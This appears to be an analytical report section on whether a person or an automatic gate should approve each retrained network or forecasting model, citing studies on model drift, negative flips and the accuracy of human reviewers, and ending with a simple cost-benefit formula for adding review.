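The UK's second approver for network changes and the designated person at an EU trading firm are useful only if they notice bad versions and waiting for them does little harm. There is a fair amount of evidence on how quickly models get worse while waiting for an update, but less on how well reviewers do, and most of that concerns people checking a model's outputs rather than a new version.

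### How fast an unchanged model gets worse

*Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (Armstrong, 2026) used five weeks of data recorded on four operators' networks in November and December 2025. Software sorted the cells into 15 categories by their behaviour in the first week, then looked for planted faults in the following weeks without updating the categories. On one network, the share of faults it detected fell from 76% to 53% over four weeks, mostly in the last two. On the other three, the share fell by two to seven percentage points.

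Armstrong, who works at Ericsson, recommends weekly updates for the first network and fortnightly ones for the others, with an extra update whenever a drift measure passes a threshold. The recommendation assumes that every update restores the original performance, which the study did not test. The drift measure is also an imperfect guide, because it rose higher on one of the steadier networks than on the one that lost the most performance.

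Liu and colleagues' analysis of Verizon data shows how risky that assumption can be. The table gives the change in average forecasting error relative to a model that was never retrained, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Retraining interval | Traffic volume | Peak active users | Dropped calls | Gaps in call audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −40% | −55% | +48% | −0.4% |
| 30 days | −31% | −44% | −1% | +3% |
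| 90 days | −17% | −16% | +8% | +42% |
| 180 days | −12% | −0.3% | −4% | +76% |
| 365 days | −2% | −5% | −6% | +6% |

For traffic volume, more frequent retraining was always better. For dropped calls, the best schedule tested was once a year, and for gaps in call audio, almost every schedule was worse than not retraining at all.

The clearest comparison of retraining schedules uses hospital data. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, which admitted about 38 emergency patients a day. With weekly retraining, the model's daily forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 2.6 beds. With monthly retraining it was off by 2.7, which was not a statistically significant difference. Without retraining, the average error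 was 7.7 beds, and by 2024 it had reached 10.6.

The unchanged model still ranked patients fairly well by their likelihood of admission, but it increasingly underestimated how many would be admitted. A validation gate that checked only the ranking would have missed most of the problem.

Drift monitors can miss problems too. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports on a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model met its targets for two monthly test windows and then fell below them. The share of its warnings that proved correct had already dropped sharply in the second window, and the usual drift indicators did not explain why.

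Some models hardly need updating. *TURBOTEST* (2025) trained a model to end internet speed tests early and found that its typical error changed by less than 2% over the next two months. In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, the original model did about as well a year later as a retrained one, probably because resistance rates had barely changed. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten kinds of model on sales data for tens of thousands of products and found that forecasts stayed accurate when the models were retrained less often.

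A fixed model can also adapt if it takes recent data as input. For district heating, *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) found that retraining after drift improved the average accuracy of eight conventional forecasters in every year from 2021 to 2024. But two general-purpose forecasters with no training on the local network were more accurate than the conventional ones, even after those were retrained. An operator using such a model would have far fewer updates to review.

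These studies suggest that many operators could wait a few days for a reviewer without losing much, and that some could retrain monthly instead of weekly. They don't justify leaving every model unchanged for years.

### When a better model makes new mistakes

A new version can be more accurate overall and still get cases wrong that the old version got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

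Suppose a model tells a phone company whether an alarm from a mast needs a site visit. On 1,000 past alarms, the current version is right 900 times. Two candidate updates are each right 920 times:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong now | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong before, right now | 30 | 90 |
| Total right | 920 | 920 |
| Negative flip rate | 10/900 = 1.1% | 70/900 = 7.8% |
| Gain in accuracy, with 95% confidence interval | 2 points (0.8 to 3.2) | 2 points (−0.5 to 4.5) |

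A gate that checks only accuracy would treat the two updates as equal. But B changes many more answers, so its gain could more easily be due to chance. B is also harder to review. In 15 minutes, an engineer could spend 90 seconds on each of A's ten new errors but only 13 seconds on each of B's 70.

A change plan that limits flips should state the denominator of the flip rate. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) measures flips as a share of all cases, which gives 1% for A and 7% for B. The standard format for 3GPP's loading policies has no field for either rate.

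*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed how new errors can affect the people who use a model. Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's advice, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when the AI was wrong, for example on blue squares.

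Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers received an updated AI that was right 85% of the time. They earned more than workers who had no update if the new version made no new kinds of error, but less if it did. In the second case they lost money even though the AI had improved, because they still trusted it in cases where it had begun to fail. Their results settled again once they had learned the new pattern. The experiment penalized mistakes heavily to imitate high-stakes work, and the loss would presumably be smaller where mistakes do less harm.

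Bansal and colleagues also trained models on real data about crime, credit and hospital deaths, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. One model of hospital deaths became clearly better at ranking patients by risk but kept only 40% of the answers it had previously got right. Weekly retraining on overlapping data should change a model much less than a 25-fold increase in data. The researchers also found that a moderate penalty for new errors during training often prevented many of them with little loss of accuracy.

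Later studies found negative flips in commercial-scale releases. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of openly available language models from four families. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, a flip rate of at least 8% for every pair. The rate may be quite different for a load balancer than for a language model.

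Sheng and Lu also looked for ways to predict the flips. The new version's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often with harder mathematics and code. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips can occur even where the old model was confident and correct, so a reviewer can't rely on checking only the cases it was unsure about.

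If a warning sign works for a particular model, the operator can send the risky cases to the old version and use the new one for the rest. Sheng and Lu demonstrated this on a small scale. Both versions must run at once, which is easier with alarm classifiers than with load balancers that steer the same phones.

### What reviewers notice and what they miss

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Larger errors were easier to spot. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

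The experts often acted no differently when they noticed an error. They gave their own ratings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. An engineer who doubts a new version may likewise approve it anyway, so a review procedure should specify what happens when a reviewer is unsure.

If reviewers of model updates performed equally well, and 50 of every 1,000 new versions were bad, they would stop 22 of the bad versions and release the other 28. They would also stop 95 good versions, so about four in five of the versions they stopped would be fine. This is an inference from a very different task. Reviewing an update could be easier, because the reviewer has test results and an old version for comparison, or harder, because one decision covers everything the model will do until the next update.

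If two reviewers each caught 44% of bad versions independently, together they would catch 69%. Adding a second reviewer would help less than that, because two engineers who read the same test report will tend to miss the same faults.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A reviewer of a network model would make the same mistake by confirming that accuracy is above the threshold without checking how the new version handles traffic from a full stadium.

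People who use a model may not notice a bad update either. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), earlier research found that users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and that people tend to assume an update is an improvement. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users take longer to adjust if they don't understand how the model's reasoning has changed, and may make avoidable errors in the meantime.

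*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested 225 participants on three kinds of task. Some received short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases, which helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. For an update, the description might read: "The new version is better on weekdays but misses one in five faults in rural cells." The participants were again judging outputs rather than updates, but reviewing an update's test results by group would provide this kind of information.

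Explanations of individual outputs have had more mixed results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right. A description of where the model fails, by contrast, gives reviewers a reason to doubt a wrong answer.

The strongest recent result in favour of human approval comes from social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared ways of producing studies with AI over 280 runs, and three experts judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. It concluded that human oversight makes such work reliable. It counted a person detecting a design flaw and refusing to approve publication as a success. That is the right way to score a safety check, but it leaves out the harm that delay can cause. The reviewers also had a whole study to examine, which gave them more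 information than an engineer gets from a page of test scores.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight they require. The policies may also do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. If the reviewer misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green therefore wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

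Green wrote about officials, such as those in courts or welfare offices, who use algorithms to help them make decisions about people. Applying his argument to model updates is an inference, but several of the conditions are the same. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review and little time. An engineer with 15 minutes per version is in the same position. After an outage, an operator could also point to the engineer's signature instead of explaining why its tests were so weak.

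The objection is less damaging if the approver has real power to refuse and the operator measures how well the review works. The operator could test reviewers by planting bad versions among the real ones, in a test system that cannot release them. One bad version might have learned from a broken counter, and another might fail only in emergencies. If reviewers stopped all 30 planted versions, the operator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of versions like those. If they stopped only 13, the operator would know that the approval step offered little protection. None of the rules in the earlier sections requires such a test.

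### A person for every version, or an automatic gate

The best argument for having a person approve every version is that a person can notice a problem nobody wrote a test for. The load forecaster learned from a failed data feed that showed a district losing 1,200 megawatts of demand overnight, and an engineer who knew this hadn't happened could have stopped it. A person can also consider things outside the data, such as a festival next weekend. The drift measurements weaken the usual objection that review is too slow. If the hospital in Perth retrained monthly instead of weekly, it would need 12 reviews a year instead of 52.

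The case for an automatic gate rests on consistency and speed. Software can compare two versions on thousands of cases, list every negative flip, and apply the same limit to every version. A human reviewer who has approved 200 harmless versions in a row may have stopped looking closely. If a bad version gets through, automatic rollback can remove it before a reviewer would have finished reading the test report. People still choose the tests and limits, and they can spend days on that instead of minutes on each version.

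A gate with poor tests passes bad versions, and a reviewer who sees only the results of those tests will probably approve them. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), retraining kept an attack detector's false alarms low, but the models detected only two of six attacks. A gate that measured only false alarms would have passed them, and an engineer who read its report might have approved them too.

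A rough calculation helps to decide whether adding a reviewer to an automatic gate is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a version is bad despite passing the gate, d the share of those versions that the reviewer stops, H the cost of the harm that one would do before rollback, and c the cost of a review, including delays to good versions. The review pays for itself if

p × d × H > c

Suppose p is 1%, d is 44% and c is $200. Review is then worthwhile if a bad version would do more than about $45,000 of harm. If reviewers are so rushed that they stop only 10% of bad versions, the threshold rises to $200,000.

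Severity and reversibility affect H. If a load balancer has tight limits on its offsets and software can roll it back within ten minutes, it will often fall below the threshold. A model that routes emergency calls will be far above it, because rollback can't undo a death. Frequency mainly affects d, since a reviewer with more versions to check has less time for each. It also affects c if the model drifts quickly, as on Armstrong's worst network, because the outdated version stays in service while the new one waits for review.

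A change is reversible in practice only if someone notices the harm in time. The forecasts in the study by Liu and colleagues extended 180 days ahead, so an operator would not know for six months how accurate a new version's first forecast had been. By then, the operator might have built masts in the wrong places. Restoring the old model would take seconds but would not undo that construction. Human review suits this kind of model because a planning forecast can wait a few days.

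Bot detection is at the other extreme, because new model versions arrive often and an operator can usually withdraw a bad one before it does lasting damage. An automatic gate with limits set by people is the better choice here, if monitoring can detect when the model blocks real visitors.

The hardest case is a model that needs frequent updates and could do severe, irreversible harm, such as an intrusion detector that can disconnect a substation. Reviewers would be too slow or too rushed, and rollback would come too late. The operator could limit the model to raising alarms and have a person or a fixed rule decide whether to disconnect. A bad version would then produce false or missed alarms, which are still dangerous, but it could no longer disconnect the substation by itself.
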